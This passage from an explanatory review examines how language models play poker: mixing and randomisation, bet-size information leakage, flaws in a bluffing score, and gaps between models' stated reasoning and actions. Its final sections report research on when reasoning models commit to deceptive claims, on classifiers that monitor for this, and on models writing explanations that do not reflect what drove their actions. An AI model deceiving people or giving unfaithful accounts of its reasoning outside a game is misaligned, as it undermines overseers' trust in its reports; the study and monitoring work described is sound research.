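**mixing = 1 − (share of the most common action),**

and the final score is the average over groups. A model that always did the same thing in every group would score zero. According to Singla and colleagues, equilibrium strategies typically score between 0.35 and 0.55, and a score below 0.30 suggests nearly deterministic play.

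The formula leaves out the hole cards. A player who always raises the best 40% of hands and always folds the rest never makes a random choice. Folding, the most common action, has a share of 60%, so the player scores 0.40, well within the range given for equilibrium play. Yet an opponent would know from each raise that the player held a hand in the top 40%. A player who bets at random 10% of the time with every hand would score only 0.10.

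The groups also combine decisions that have little in common. A player who checks whenever possible and folds to every bet could score as high as 0.50 if they faced a bet in half of their decisions.

Mixing means doing different things with the same hand in the same spot, so the correct test is to repeat an identical prompt and count the answers. Shadarevian and colleagues ran the prompt ten times for each decision where an equilibrium player has to mix. GPT-6 Astra gave more than one answer at only 9% of these decisions. The strongest models nearly always chose the action that the equilibrium uses more often, while weaker models more often settled on the rarer one.

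The researchers measured how far each model's answers were from the equilibrium mixture, after subtracting the distance that chance would produce in ten answers. With two actions, a distance of 0.19 means the model's betting rate is off by about 19 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's distance was 0.19, Claude Fable 5.1's was 0.22 and Llama 3.3's was 0.39. Shadarevian and colleagues conclude that no model mixes as the equilibrium does, but GPT-5.4's distance was only 0.07 and its margin of error reached zero, so the test could not clearly distinguish it from a model that mixes correctly.

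Ten repetitions are too few to detect rare actions reliably. A model that bluffs with a certain hand 10% of the time has a 35% chance of never doing so in ten attempts, but a 4% chance in 30. The researcher also has to make sure the software isn't suppressing the randomness. Shadarevian and colleagues queried Google's models with a fixed seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so those models repeated the same answer ten times whatever their real tendencies were.

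As in the nine-card game, a model can fail this test and still have a balanced strategy. For example, it might always bluff with 7♥6♥ and always check 7♠6♠ on a river where neither suit matters. A researcher therefore also needs the bluff share across all hands.

### Can a language model randomise when told to?

A model might fail to mix because it lacks the right probabilities or because it can't follow them. Researchers can isolate the second problem by stating the probabilities in the prompt.

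In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and repeated each request 100 times. When asked for "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" almost every time. Above 50%, they switched to "1". In one practical problem, five models correctly calculated that they should choose option A 40% of the time, but then almost never chose it.

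Newer models behave the same way. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six models to choose between two letters at nine different probabilities. When one letter was supposed to be more likely, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose it every time. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, when about 166 would have been correct. Reasoning before answering made the choices more rigid. Qwen3.8's average error rose from 9 percentage points when it answered immediately to 18 when it reasoned first.

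In poker, a model with this habit that planned to bluff one time in three would never bluff. In *Skill Issue*, Gemma bet 1.7% of the time with jacks. This habit could explain that rate, but so could Gemma never considering bluffing, and the bet rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

Averaging across prompts can make a model that never mixes appear to mix. Foster also had the models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice. As the matching player in the symmetric version, Gemma 4 chose the option listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 of its replies. Foster listed each option first in half of the prompts, so Gemma chose each one exactly half the time overall, which is the equilibrium rate. A poker researcher who pools results from different prompts, seats or languages could also mistake a fixed rule for mixing.

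Foster then raised the matching player's prize for one of the options. At equilibrium, this player should still choose each option half the time, because that frequency depends only on the opponent's prizes. But with the prize quadrupled, all six models chose that option at least 95% of the time, much as people had in an earlier experiment. In their reasoning, several models calculated the equilibrium mixture correctly and then gave reasons for choosing one option. Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin and continued, "But since I have to pick one".

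### What temperature does

Raising the temperature may do little to remedy this. When Yang and Zhang set Gemini 2.5 Pro to the maximum of 2, its answers hardly changed. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), a study of six models choosing random numbers, temperature had a marked effect on Gemini 2.0 for prompts in Spanish and almost none on the others.

The mathematics shows why temperature is a poor tool for this purpose. Suppose a model replies with a single word, "bet" or "check", without reasoning first. If the odds of a bet are r at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T they are

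**r^(1/T).**

A higher temperature therefore moves every betting rate towards 50%, whatever the correct rate is. If a model bets a jack 5% of the time at a temperature of 1 but should bet it a third of the time, raising the temperature to about 4.2 would correct that rate. But the model would then also bet 25% of the time with a hand that it should never bet and that it bets only 1% of the time at a temperature of 1.

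Temperatures this high are also unusable in practice. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) reports that above 1.5, the replies contained so much random text that the researchers could no longer find the result of a coin flip. In Foster's experiments, higher temperatures made Qwen3.8's immediate answers less extreme, but none of the three models tested this way reached the stated probabilities at any setting.

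### Memory, random numbers and training

Showing a model its earlier choices brings its average closer to the target but creates a new pattern. Foster had models make ten choices in a row with their previous answers in view. When one letter was supposed to have a probability of one in three, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. Independent random choices would do that in about 12. In poker matches where the prompt includes the history of play, a model that fills a quota of bluffs can have the right share of bluffs and still be predictable, because an opponent who has just seen it bluff can infer that another bluff is less likely.

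*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that the bias in four models' coin flips varied with how the prompt described the probabilities. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that after training on mathematical distributions, 12 models became better at random sampling, even from distributions they had not trained on.

The most effective remedy in Foster's study was a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. A model told to choose a letter a third of the time could choose it whenever the number was below one third. With this tool, the average error of all six models fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, about what chance alone would produce.

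In matching pennies, where the prompt did not state the probabilities, some models did not use the tool. Gemma 4 requested a number in 98% of its decisions in the symmetric game but in only 7% when one prize was larger. Against four of the six models, an opponent who had studied their choices could still earn 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff.

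## How much do bet sizes reveal about the hidden cards?

The imaginary model that bluffed mostly with half-pot bets was easy to beat because its bet sizes hinted at its cards. Leakage measures how much information, in bits, a player's bets give about the hidden cards. Good players leak information too, so a researcher also has to work out how much an opponent could gain from that information.

### Entropy and mutual information

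Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is. If a hand X can fall into several classes, each with probability p(x), its entropy is

**H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).**

A hand that is equally likely to be strong or weak has an entropy of one bit, the same as a coin toss. If the hand is strong nine times in ten, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because an observer can already make a good guess.

Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing the bet Y reduces that uncertainty:

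**I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).**

The last term is the entropy that remains after the observer sees the bet, averaged over all the bets the player makes. If the bets are independent of the cards, the mutual information is zero.

Suppose a player's hands are equally likely to be strong or weak. The player bets large with 80% of strong hands and 40% of weak hands, and bets small with the rest. In 100 hands, we would expect the following.

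| | Large bets | Small bets |
|---|---|---|
| Strong hands | 40 | 10 |
| Weak hands | 20 | 30 |
| Share of weak hands | 33% | 75% |
| Remaining entropy | 0.92 bits | 0.81 bits |

Large bets make up 60% of all bets, so the average remaining entropy is 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.81, or about 0.88 bits. The entropy was one bit before the bet, so the leakage is about 0.12 bits. An observer who guesses "strong" after a large bet and "weak" after a small one is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% without seeing the bet.

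### Why good players leak

Players can reveal some private information without being exploited, so *Student of Games*, a paper on a general game-playing algorithm, is right only in a limited sense when it says that they must avoid revealing it. In the example, a third of the large bets come from weak hands, the equilibrium bluff share for a pot-sized bet. A large bet raises the chance of a strong hand from 50% to 67%, but an opponent with a middling hand still gains nothing by calling.

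The small bets in the example are not balanced. Three-quarters of them come from weak hands, but at equilibrium, bluffs make up less than half of the bets of any size. The player would do better to check some of those weak hands, even though doing so would reveal more about its cards.

Suppose the pot is $100, a large bet is $100 and a small bet is $50. The opponent always has a middling hand, which beats every weak hand and loses to every strong one. They know the player's strategy, can't raise, and choose the better of calling and folding. We count a check as a bet of zero when we calculate the leakage.

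| Player's strategy | Leakage | Average winnings per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Check every hand | 0 bits | $50 |
| Bet $100 with every hand | 0 bits | $50 |
| Bet large or small, as in the example | 0.12 bits | $60 |
| Bet $100 with every strong hand and half of the weak ones, check the rest | 0.31 bits | $75 |
| Bet $100 with every strong hand, check every weak one | 1 bit | $50 |

The fourth strategy is the equilibrium for a pot-sized bet. It reveals half of its weak hands by checking, but those hands would have lost at showdown anyway. A player who reveals everything wins the same amount as one who reveals nothing, and both win less than the equilibrium player.

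Using several bet sizes also leaks information about the cards, because the right proportion of bluffs depends on the size. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes a small game in which a player can bet $10 or $1 into a $2 pot. To make an opponent with a middling hand indifferent between calling and folding, the player would have to be bluffing on 45% of the $10 bets and 25% of the $1 bets. If the player used both sizes equally often, the size would reveal about 0.03 bits per bet about whether the player was bluffing.

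Bets reveal far more in the equilibrium that Spears describes for bets of any size, where each size comes from one strong hand and one weak one. If we divided the hands into 1,000 equal classes, an opponent would start with about ten bits of uncertainty and have at most one bit left after seeing a bet. Spears admits that this "feels like the bettor is giving away too much information", but the strategy works as long as the bluffs and value bets are balanced.

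The balance depends on how quickly the bet size changes as the hand gets stronger. If the size changes quickly, few hands share nearly the same size. Write s for the bet as a fraction of the pot. The formula for the bluff share requires s bluffs for every 1 + s value bets, so the slopes of the two parts of the betting curve must satisfy

**(slope for value bets) / (slope for bluffs) = s / (1 + s),**

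ignoring their signs. For a pot-sized bet, the value-betting curve must be half as steep as the bluffing curve.

Spears also studies a version with a smallest and a largest permitted bet, which has many equilibria. The bettor needs the right number of bluffs at each size, but it doesn't matter which weak hand goes with which size. A bettor that assigned sizes to its bluffs at random could reveal fewer bits about its cards and would earn the same against a good opponent, because a good opponent never calls with a hand that loses to a bluff.

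### What leakage costs

Two players can leak the same number of bits about their cards and lose very different amounts of money as a result. Suppose each player bets either $99 or $101 into a $100 pot, so an opponent gets nearly the same odds for calling either bet.

| | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bets that are $99 | 50% | 33% |
| Bluff share at $99 | 44% | 20% |
| Bluff share at $101 | 22% | 5% |
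| Leakage | 0.04 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Opponent's gain from noticing the pattern | About $17 per bet | $0 |

Player A's bets are bluffs a third of the time overall, so an opponent who ignores the difference in size breaks even whether they call or fold. An opponent who notices the difference can call only the $99 bets and gain about $33 on each. Player B bluffs too rarely for a call to be profitable at either size, so the opponent should fold every time, whether or not they notice the difference.

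Revealing information about its cards through bet sizes costs a model money only if the information changes what the opponent should do. To measure the loss, a researcher can calculate the opponent's best response to each bet size and compare its earnings with those of the best response that ignores the link between bet sizes and cards. The researcher should calculate the responses from half of the hands and test them on the other half. Otherwise, the opponent will seem to profit from patterns that arose by chance.

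This estimate is the most an opponent could gain from the leak. A real opponent would first have to learn how the bets relate to the cards, often without seeing the cards behind most bets. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* assumes that the bettor's card is never revealed and says that no algorithm was previously known even for this simplified case. The estimate may therefore be much higher than what an opponent could win in a short match.

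### Estimating leakage from a log

As with the bet-rate curve, the researcher starts with many decisions from one spot or a group of similar ones. The researcher then converts each bet to a fraction of the pot and sorts the bets into a few sizes, with checks as a separate category. For example, in one hand that Singla and colleagues reproduce, Claude Opus 4.6 bet $130 into a $250 pot, or 52% of the pot. The researcher also sorts the hands into classes of strength, counts how often each class occurs with each bet size, and calculates the mutual information from those counts.

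The result will usually be too high, because a small sample contains accidental patterns. With r classes of hand, c bet sizes and N decisions, the average error when bets and cards are unrelated is approximately

**(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.**

For three classes of hand, four bet sizes and 50 decisions, this error is about 0.09 bits. A player whose bets had nothing to do with their cards would therefore seem to reveal almost as much as the player in the two-size example. With 500 decisions, the error would fall to about 0.009 bits.

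The researcher can estimate the error directly by shuffling the hands among the decisions, as with the bet-rate curve, and then subtract the average leakage of the shuffles from the original result. If 50 decisions had exactly the proportions in the two-size example, the measured leakage would be 0.12 bits, and fewer than 1% of shuffles would give a value that high. Subtracting the average can overcorrect when some hands never lead to certain bets, so the researcher should report both the original and corrected figures.

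Leakage also depends on how finely the researcher sorts the hands and bets. With only two classes of hand, leakage cannot exceed one bit. A comparison between two models is therefore fair only if the researcher uses the same spots and categories for both.

If a model's weights are public, a researcher may be able to read the probability of each bet directly instead of sampling bets. Sobotka and colleagues gave a model the same betting history with each possible private card and recorded the probability it assigned to each action. They used these probabilities to test how well models update their beliefs about an opponent, but a researcher could also use them to calculate the leakage at that decision. This works only when the model answers immediately, because a model that reasons first may settle on its bet while reasoning.

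### Training a program to guess the hand

Another approach is to train a simple program to predict a player's hand from their bets, then test it on hands it wasn't trained on. The program can use details that are lost when bets are sorted into a few sizes. For example, a model might bet round numbers when it is bluffing and less regular amounts when its hand is strong.

The program should give a probability for each class of hand instead of a single guess. For each test hand, the researcher takes −log₂ of the probability the program gave to the correct class. The average of these values is the remaining uncertainty, and subtracting it from the original entropy gives an estimate of the leakage. If the test hands are new, the estimate won't be too high on average, but it will be too low if the program predicts poorly.

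Accuracy alone can miss leakage. Player B is value betting 95% of the time with one bet size and 80% with the other, so the best guess for either size is a value bet. That guess is right 90% of the time whether or not the program uses the bet size, even though the sizes leak 0.04 bits.

Sobotka and colleagues applied a stricter version of this method to a game in which players repeatedly choose between two actions. They trained a predictor on one small block of data at a time, tested it on each new block before training on it, and counted all of its errors. A predictor that needs a lot of data to find a pattern therefore scores badly. This method would suit poker, where an opponent also has to learn while playing.

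### Winning and losing players online

The largest study of information in poker bets is of human players. Frey, Williams and Albino (2016), in *Cognitive information encryption in the expert management of strategic uncertainty*, analysed 1.75 million two-player hands of no-limit hold'em played on PokerStars over about three weeks in 2009. More than 35,000 people took part, according to UC Davis' *Success Is Not Just How You Play Your Cards*.

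The researchers compared players who made an average profit per hand, about 10–15% of the total, with the worse half of the players who lost money. They classified players separately at each of seven levels of stakes, with big blinds from $0.25 to $10. They focused on the player who acted second in a hand and looked at three variables:

- the player's own wager, which could be none (a check or fold), small (up to one big blind) or large (more than one big blind);
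- the opponent's wager, with the same three classes;
- the player's private hand, which could be weak, strong or unseen.

Frey and colleagues then measured how much the opponent's wager and the private hand together revealed about the player's wager. If W is the player's wager, C the private cards and O the opponent's wager, this total splits into four parts:

**I(W; C, O) = unique to C + unique to O + redundant + synergistic.**

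Redundant information is available from either source. To calculate it, the researchers measured how much information each source gave about each class of wager, took the smaller amount for each class, and averaged those amounts. A source's unique information is its mutual information with the wager minus the redundant information. Synergistic information is the rest of the total, and it is available only to someone who knows both sources.

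Suppose a player bets big with a strong hand after the opponent bets small, and with a weak hand after the opponent bets big. In the other two cases, the player bets small. If all four cases are equally likely, neither the player's cards nor the opponent's bet alone helps predict the player's bet. Together they predict it perfectly, so the whole bit of information is synergistic.

| Information about the player's wager | Comparison |
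|---|---|
| Total | No difference |
| Unique to the private cards | Zero for both groups |
| Unique to the opponent's wager | Higher for losing players |
| Redundant | Higher for winning players |
| Synergistic | Higher for winning players |

The winners' wagers were also as varied as the losers', as measured by entropy. But the losers' wagers depended more on the opponent's wager alone, while the winners combined the opponent's wager with their own cards. Frey and colleagues call this a form of encryption, because someone who can't see the player's cards can't work out how the opponent's wager influenced the player.

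This doesn't mean that winning players were better at hiding their cards. The relevant measure of leakage is what a wager reveals about the cards to an opponent who already knows what they themselves wagered. The definitions above imply that

**I(W; C | O) = unique to C + synergistic.**

The part unique to the cards was zero, so the leakage equals the synergistic part, which was higher for winning players. In the example with four cases, an opponent who knew the player's rule could tell from every bet whether the hand was strong or weak. The winners' bets were harder to explain without seeing the cards, but they seem to have revealed more about the cards to an opponent who knew their strategy. This is consistent with the earlier table, where the most profitable strategy leaked more than several less profitable ones.

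The data are too limited to settle this question. About 85% of the private hands were unseen, and Frey and colleagues treated "unseen" as a third class of hand. But players who fold never show their cards, so this class partly reflects what players did rather than what they held. Winning players' cards were also visible slightly more often than losing players' at six of the seven stakes, which could explain some of the difference between winners and losers.

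When the researchers repeated the analysis using only hands with visible cards, the overall difference in synergy disappeared, but a small difference remained for large bets. The original result was supported by two other checks, one limited to the first round of betting and one that included players in both positions.

The wager classes are also crude. At a table with a $2 big blind, a $3 bet counts as large even if the pot is $40. The main analysis combines all four betting rounds and counts calls as wagers. Because a player who calls has to match the opponent's bet, some of the link between the two players' wagers comes from the rules. Albino said in UConn Today's *Poker Has a ‘Tell’ About Strategic Thinkers* that real-world data of this kind contain "a lot of possible confounding factors".

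### A score that doesn't use the cards

Singla and colleagues do score language models on their bet sizes, but their score doesn't measure leakage. They sort bets by size into seven groups, from less than a quarter of the pot to more than one and a half times the pot. They then compare the share of bets in each group with a reference taken from published solver results:

**S = 1 − ½ Σ |observed share − reference share|.**

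The overall score combines values of S calculated separately for five kinds of bet, including continuation bets and reraises before the flop. DeepSeek had the highest score, at 0.79, and Kimi the lowest, at 0.36.

The formula compares bet sizes with the reference, but not with the player's cards. The table below applies it to the continuation bets of two imaginary players. One always bets half the pot, and the other bets more with better hands, in exactly the proportions the reference gives.

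| Bet as a share of the pot | Reference | Always half the pot | Larger bets with better hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–40% | 45% | 0% | Worst 45% of hands |
| 40–60% | 30% | 100% | Next 30% |
| 60–80% | 15% | 0% | Next 15% |
| 80–110% | 8% | 0% | Next 8% |
| 110–150% | 2% | 0% | Best 2% |
| **Score** | | **0.30** | **1.00** |
| **Leakage from bet size** | | **0 bits** | **1.85 bits** |

The second player gets a perfect score even though every bet tells the opponent how strong their hand is. The first player's sizes reveal nothing, but the score is only 0.30. (Singla and colleagues say that a player who always bets half the pot would score about 0.55, but their own reference figures give 0.30 for continuation bets.)

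The score also depends on the number of bets, because a small sample rarely matches the reference probabilities closely. Singla and colleagues include any kind of bet that a model made at least ten times. A player who chose sizes at random with exactly the reference probabilities would score only about 0.82 on average over 15 continuation bets. DeepSeek's 0.79 may therefore be close to what such a player would usually score, depending on how many bets of each kind DeepSeek made.

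A low score still shows that a model's bet sizes are unusual for a strong player, although Singla and colleagues describe the references as indicative because the solver results came from similar but not identical conditions. To learn whether the sizes reveal the cards, a researcher would have to calculate the mutual information between the two, and the same logs contain all the data needed.

### What is known about language models

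No published study appears to have measured in bits how much language models' bet sizes reveal about their cards. Provost and colleagues write that the models' predictable ranges leak information, but don't say how much.

Sobotka and colleagues came closest to measuring how much bet sizes reveal. They trained probes to predict an opponent's card in a 20-card version of Kuhn poker with seven bet sizes, from 1 to 50 chips. On new games, the probes did significantly better than guessing at random or always naming the most common card. The model's own card rules out only one of the 20 possibilities, so nearly all the information about the opponent's card must have come from the betting.

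The models' betting revealed something about their cards, but the experiment doesn't isolate bet sizes, because the probes could also have relied on who had checked, called or folded. The probes could use only what the observing model had detected, so a better observer might have learned more from the same bets.

*SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) measured leakage directly in a word game. A language model received a list of up to 12 words, one of which was secret, and wrote a short message. The message had to show an ally who knew the secret word that the model knew it too, without helping an outsider pick the word from the list. Three other language models played both the ally and the outsider.

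If p is the probability that the outsider gives to the secret word and n is the number of words, the leakage score is

**100 × (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n),**

with negative values counted as zero. Random guessing scores 0 and certainty scores 100. Avsian and Heck score usefulness to the ally in the same way.

| Source of the message | Usefulness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 | 92 | 59 |
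| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 12 |
| A random word | 8 | 8 |

People leaked much less than the models that were about as useful to the ally. Gemini leaked even less than people did, but mainly because its messages revealed little about the secret word to anyone. Similarly, a poker player who checks every hand reveals nothing but gains little by it. Asking GPT-5.4 to reason before answering raised its usefulness to 84, but also raised its leakage to 68.

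We can't infer from these scores how the same models would bet. The word game requires a model to give some information to an ally, whereas a poker player has no ally. The model also chooses a single message for each secret word, while a balanced betting strategy depends on using the same bet size with different hands.

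## Does the model know that it is bluffing?

A record of cards and bets can show that a model bluffs at a profitable rate, but not why it bet a particular weak hand. If the model bluffed on purpose, it must have had information that its hand was probably behind and that the opponent might fold, and this information must have influenced the bet. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in models' written reasons and internal computations. They have had more success identifying what information a model had than showing that it influenced the bet.

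### A score for intentional bluffing

Singla and colleagues give each model a bluffing score from 0 to 1. They treat any bet or raise after the flop as a bluff if the model's equity is below 35%, and then combine four measures:

**score = 0.40S + 0.25A + 0.20F + 0.15D.**

- S is the share of bluffs after which every remaining opponent folded.
- A is the share of bluffs for which the model's note showed that it knew its hand was weak.
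- F is the share of bluffs on boards that the researchers consider favourable for bluffing.
- D is half the share of the model's calls that it made with less than 35% equity, divided by the share of its bets and raises that were bluffs. It can't exceed 1.

The researchers measure A by using another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, as a judge. They give it the note, the cards, the pot and the equity, but instruct it to decide from the note alone whether the player "show[ed] awareness that their hand was weak" when it bet.

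Grok 4 had the highest score, 0.83. The table compares Grok 4 with an imaginary player who bets and calls at random, describes its cards accurately in its notes, and faces opponents who fold as often as Grok 4's did.

| Measure | Weight | Grok 4 | Random player |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: everyone folded | 40% | 67% | 67% |
| A: aware of weakness | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| F: favourable board | 20% | 83% | 83% |
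| D: weak calls relative to bluffs | 15% | 95% | 50% |
| **Score** | | **0.83** | **0.76** |

Singla and colleagues interpret a score above 0.70 as a sign that a model bluffs at appropriate frequencies and on good boards, and can explain its intent. The random player also scores above 0.70, although it has no strategy. Weak hands make up roughly the same share of its bets as of its calls, so D is about one half, and the other three measures don't distinguish it from Grok.

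Grok's score is also based on only six bluffs, out of about 110 bets and raises after the flop. Four of the six succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 30% to 90%. That uncertainty alone could put the score between 0.68 and 0.92. Singla and colleagues require 20 bluffs for full confidence. They also added the equity calculation after some early sessions, so the score can't include bluffs from those sessions.

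The success rate depends heavily on how often the opponents fold, as it did for the two programs in Leduc hold'em. It also penalises bluffs that take more than one bet. When Grok bet A♥8♣ in the opening hand, DeepSeek called on the flop and folded on the turn. If both bets counted as bluffs, the first would be scored as a failure and the second as a success, although Grok's plan worked.

Most boards pass the test for a favourable board. A board qualifies if it contains an ace, king or queen, a pair, or three cards of one suit, or if it has no card above a nine. A flop fails only if its highest card is a ten or a jack, its ranks are all different and its suits are not all the same. Only 3,840 of the 22,100 possible flops fail, so 83% are favourable. The share rises to nearly 90% on the turn and above 95% on the river. Five of Grok's six bluffs were on favourable boards, about as many as chance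 would produce. Singla and colleagues describe the flop in the opening hand, 2♦10♦3♠, as a favourable place to bluff, although it fails their test.

The last measure, D, rises as bluffs become rarer. If Grok had bluffed with 11% of its bets and raises instead of 5.5%, this part of its score would have fallen from 0.14 to 0.07. A player that never bluffed would get the full 0.15, as long as it made at least 2% of its calls with weak hands.

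### What the cut-off and the judge miss

The 35% cut-off does not change with the number of opponents. Against one opponent, an average hand has an equity of 50%, so a hand with 34% is clearly weak. Against three opponents, an average hand has only 25%, so a hand with 34% is better than average. A player might bet it for value, but the bet would count as a bluff.

Singla and colleagues also don't say which hands their program deals to the opponents when it calculates equity. This matters for the opening hand, which they report contributed to Grok's score. Grok's equity on the turn could fall below the cut-off only if the program counted opponents besides DeepSeek, perhaps including players who had already folded.

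The judge's question helps rule out some mistakes. If a model bets because it wrongly thinks it has a flush, its note won't show that it knows its hand is weak. But the judge doesn't check whether the model bet in order to make someone fold. A model could write, "I have nothing, but the player who raised should bet again", and the judge would have to count a bet made out of habit as an intentional bluff.

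A model can also wrongly think its hand is weak. Singla and colleagues separately score how accurately models estimate their equity, and for that score they treat "air", the word Grok used in the opening hand, as a claim of 15% equity. But Grok was ahead of more than half of the hands an opponent could have held. Its note is good evidence that it thought it was bluffing, but not that its hand was weak.

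The score covers only bets and raises after the flop, so it leaves out one of the clearest plans to make an opponent fold. Claude Opus 4.6 held A♥Q♥ before the flop when Grok raised to $300. Claude reraised and wrote that, according to its notes from earlier hands, this opponent folded to such reraises. It worked out what it would collect if Grok folded and estimated its equity at about 40% if Grok went all-in instead, and Grok folded.

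The judge may also have been more generous to GPT-5.4 than to the other players. Singla and colleagues say that they took the judge from a family of models that was not playing, but they name GPT-5.4-mini, and GPT-5.4 was one of the seven players. They cite evidence that language models tend to favour text from their own family. Grok comes from a different company, so this bias would not have raised its score.

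### When a model argues for one action and takes another

A model may also write sensible reasons and then act against them. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, call this a "knowing–doing gap". In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-3B held 3♣10♥, wrote that the hand was not strong and that folding was best, and then raised. A judge who asked only whether the model knew its hand was weak would call this raise an intentional bluff, even though the model had just written that it should fold.

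Lin and colleagues measured such mismatches by having GPT-4.1-mini score 20 explanations from each of five models. A 2 for consistency means that the reasoning fully supports the action, and a 2 for factual accuracy means that its claims about the game are correct. These are the averages for Leduc hold'em.

| Model | Factual accuracy | Consistency with the action |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.18 | 1.53 |
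| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| o4-mini | 1.56 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.73 | 1.87 |

The averages don't show how many explanations contradicted the action. An average of 1.53 could mean about 23% of the explanations scored 0, or 47% scored 1. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures are about 7% and 13%. Lin and colleagues say they calculated the proportion of mismatches, but they don't report it.

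Every model scored lower for factual accuracy than for consistency, and the same was true in limit hold'em. GPT-4o, for example, proposed folding K♠10♣ as a weak hand, although the hand's equity was about 60%. Errors about the game may therefore explain more of these models' strange bets than a failure to follow their own reasoning. The models are also older than those in *Poker Arena*, and the larger ones were generally more consistent, so mismatches between reasoning and bets may be rarer now.

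It is unclear how well the judge detects mismatches. GPT-4.1-mini judged itself as well as the other models, and in Leduc it gave itself the highest consistency score. Lin and colleagues adjusted its instructions using a small set of good, medium and poor explanations, but then tested it on 20 exemplary ones, which all scored 2, and compared it with GPT-5 on explanations that both judges rated nearly perfect. A judge that missed most contradictions could have passed both tests.

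### Agreement is not proof of cause

A model's explanation may not have influenced its action, even when it supports that action. To improve Qwen2.5-7B, for example, Lin and colleagues trained it on about 5,000 explanations that GPT-5-mini wrote for actions a solver had already chosen. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model based on the solver's assessment of its actions.

In Leduc, the judge's scores rose from 0.95 to 1.93 for game-theoretic reasoning, from 1.68 to 1.86 for consistency, and from 0.86 to only 1.06 for factual accuracy. In one case, the trained model described calling as the best action when the rules didn't allow a call. Its explanations now sounded professional and matched its actions, but it had learned to write them from examples in which the reasons came after the decision.

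Sobotka and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that language models can give plausible explanations of their behaviour that don't reflect the computations behind it. The short notes in *Poker Arena* may have this problem. Grok had extended reasoning switched on, so it may have chosen its bet during that reasoning and then written a note of two or three sentences to justify it.

A better test is to hold part of the reasoning fixed and see how the rest changes. If the model bets far more often when its reasoning includes a certain sentence, that sentence has influenced the bet, whether or not it accurately describes the model's motives.

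### When a model commits to a false claim

Merrill and Srivastava applied this test to the card game Bluff and their four other tasks. They used four open models that write out their reasoning before they act. They sampled several responses from the same starting position and kept one that ended honestly and one that ended in deception. In Bluff, a response was deceptive if the announced rank didn't match the cards.

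They then cut off the reasoning after a sentence, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted the deceptive endings. If k is the number of sentences kept, the estimated deception rate is

**p(k) = (deceptive endings after sentence k) / 50.**

Merrill and Srivastava say that a model commits to deceiving at sentence k if p(k) exceeds p(k − 1) by more than 0.3. For example, a rise from 10 to 40 deceptive endings out of 50 would count. A difference of 0.3 is about three standard errors, so chance alone would rarely produce it at any one sentence.

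| Model | Deceptive responses with a commitment sentence | Average position in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58% | 67% of the way through |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 41% | 58% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 16% | 57% |

These figures combine all five tasks, so they may not be typical of Bluff. Sudden commitments came, on average, a little after the middle of the reasoning. But for three of the four models, most deceptive responses had no sudden commitment. In those responses, the model may have gradually become more likely to deceive, or may have been likely to do so from the start. The researchers could also have missed some commitments, since they tested only 14 or 15 points in each response and responses averaged between 43 and 70 sentences.

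The models could also commit suddenly to honesty, as they did in 71% of the honest responses from gpt-oss-20B and 21% of those from R1-Distill Qwen-7B.

Merrill and Srivastava kept only positions in which a model was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive, which limits what these numbers mean. If a model made a false claim every time it had a certain hand, that hand would be missing from the data. The data would therefore under-represent a player who decides to bluff as soon as they see their cards.

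People could often recognise the commitment in the text. Merrill and Srivastava showed workers 100 extracts from deceptive responses, each ending just before the commitment sentence. A majority of the workers predicted deception for 26% of the extracts, and for 79% when the commitment sentence was included. However, the sentence may only state the decision, not what caused it.

### Signals inside the model

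Merrill and Srivastava also trained classifiers to predict the commitment sentences, using four of the tasks for training and the fifth for testing. They used a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Classifiers that used only the words scored between 0.47 and 0.54. The best ones combined the model's internal state with its attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier part of the text. They scored between 0.70 and 0.76, depending on the model. That is clearly better than chance, but monitoring a model with these classifiers would still produce many false alarms.

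To test whether these internal signals affect behaviour, the researchers used examples from Bluff to look for attention heads, the components that direct a model's attention, that made deceptive sentences more likely. They selected between 0.8% and 8.3% of each model's heads and replaced their activity during a deceptive sentence with activity from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. This reduced the average probability of the words in the deceptive sentence by 45–75% in Bluff and by 31–77% in the other tasks. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads usually reduced it by less than 15%.

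This is good evidence that those heads help produce the sentences, but a model less likely to write one deceptive sentence can still write another. In a more direct test on R1-Distill Qwen-7B, the researchers pushed the same heads towards honesty while the model wrote the next 50 tokens, or pieces of words. The share of deceptive endings fell from 63% to 52%.

Cutting off the reasoning should work for poker. A researcher could stop the model after each sentence of its reasoning and count how often it then bets a weak hand. A jump in that rate after a sentence about the opponent's tendency to fold would support a planned bluff, while a jump after "the player who raised should bet again" would point to habit.

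The exact labels don't carry over to poker, so the researcher would have to decide which hands are weak enough for a bet to count as a bluff. None of Merrill and Srivastava's tasks involves betting, so the heads they found may not matter for it. The method also requires restarting the model from the middle of its reasoning, which is straightforward with open models.

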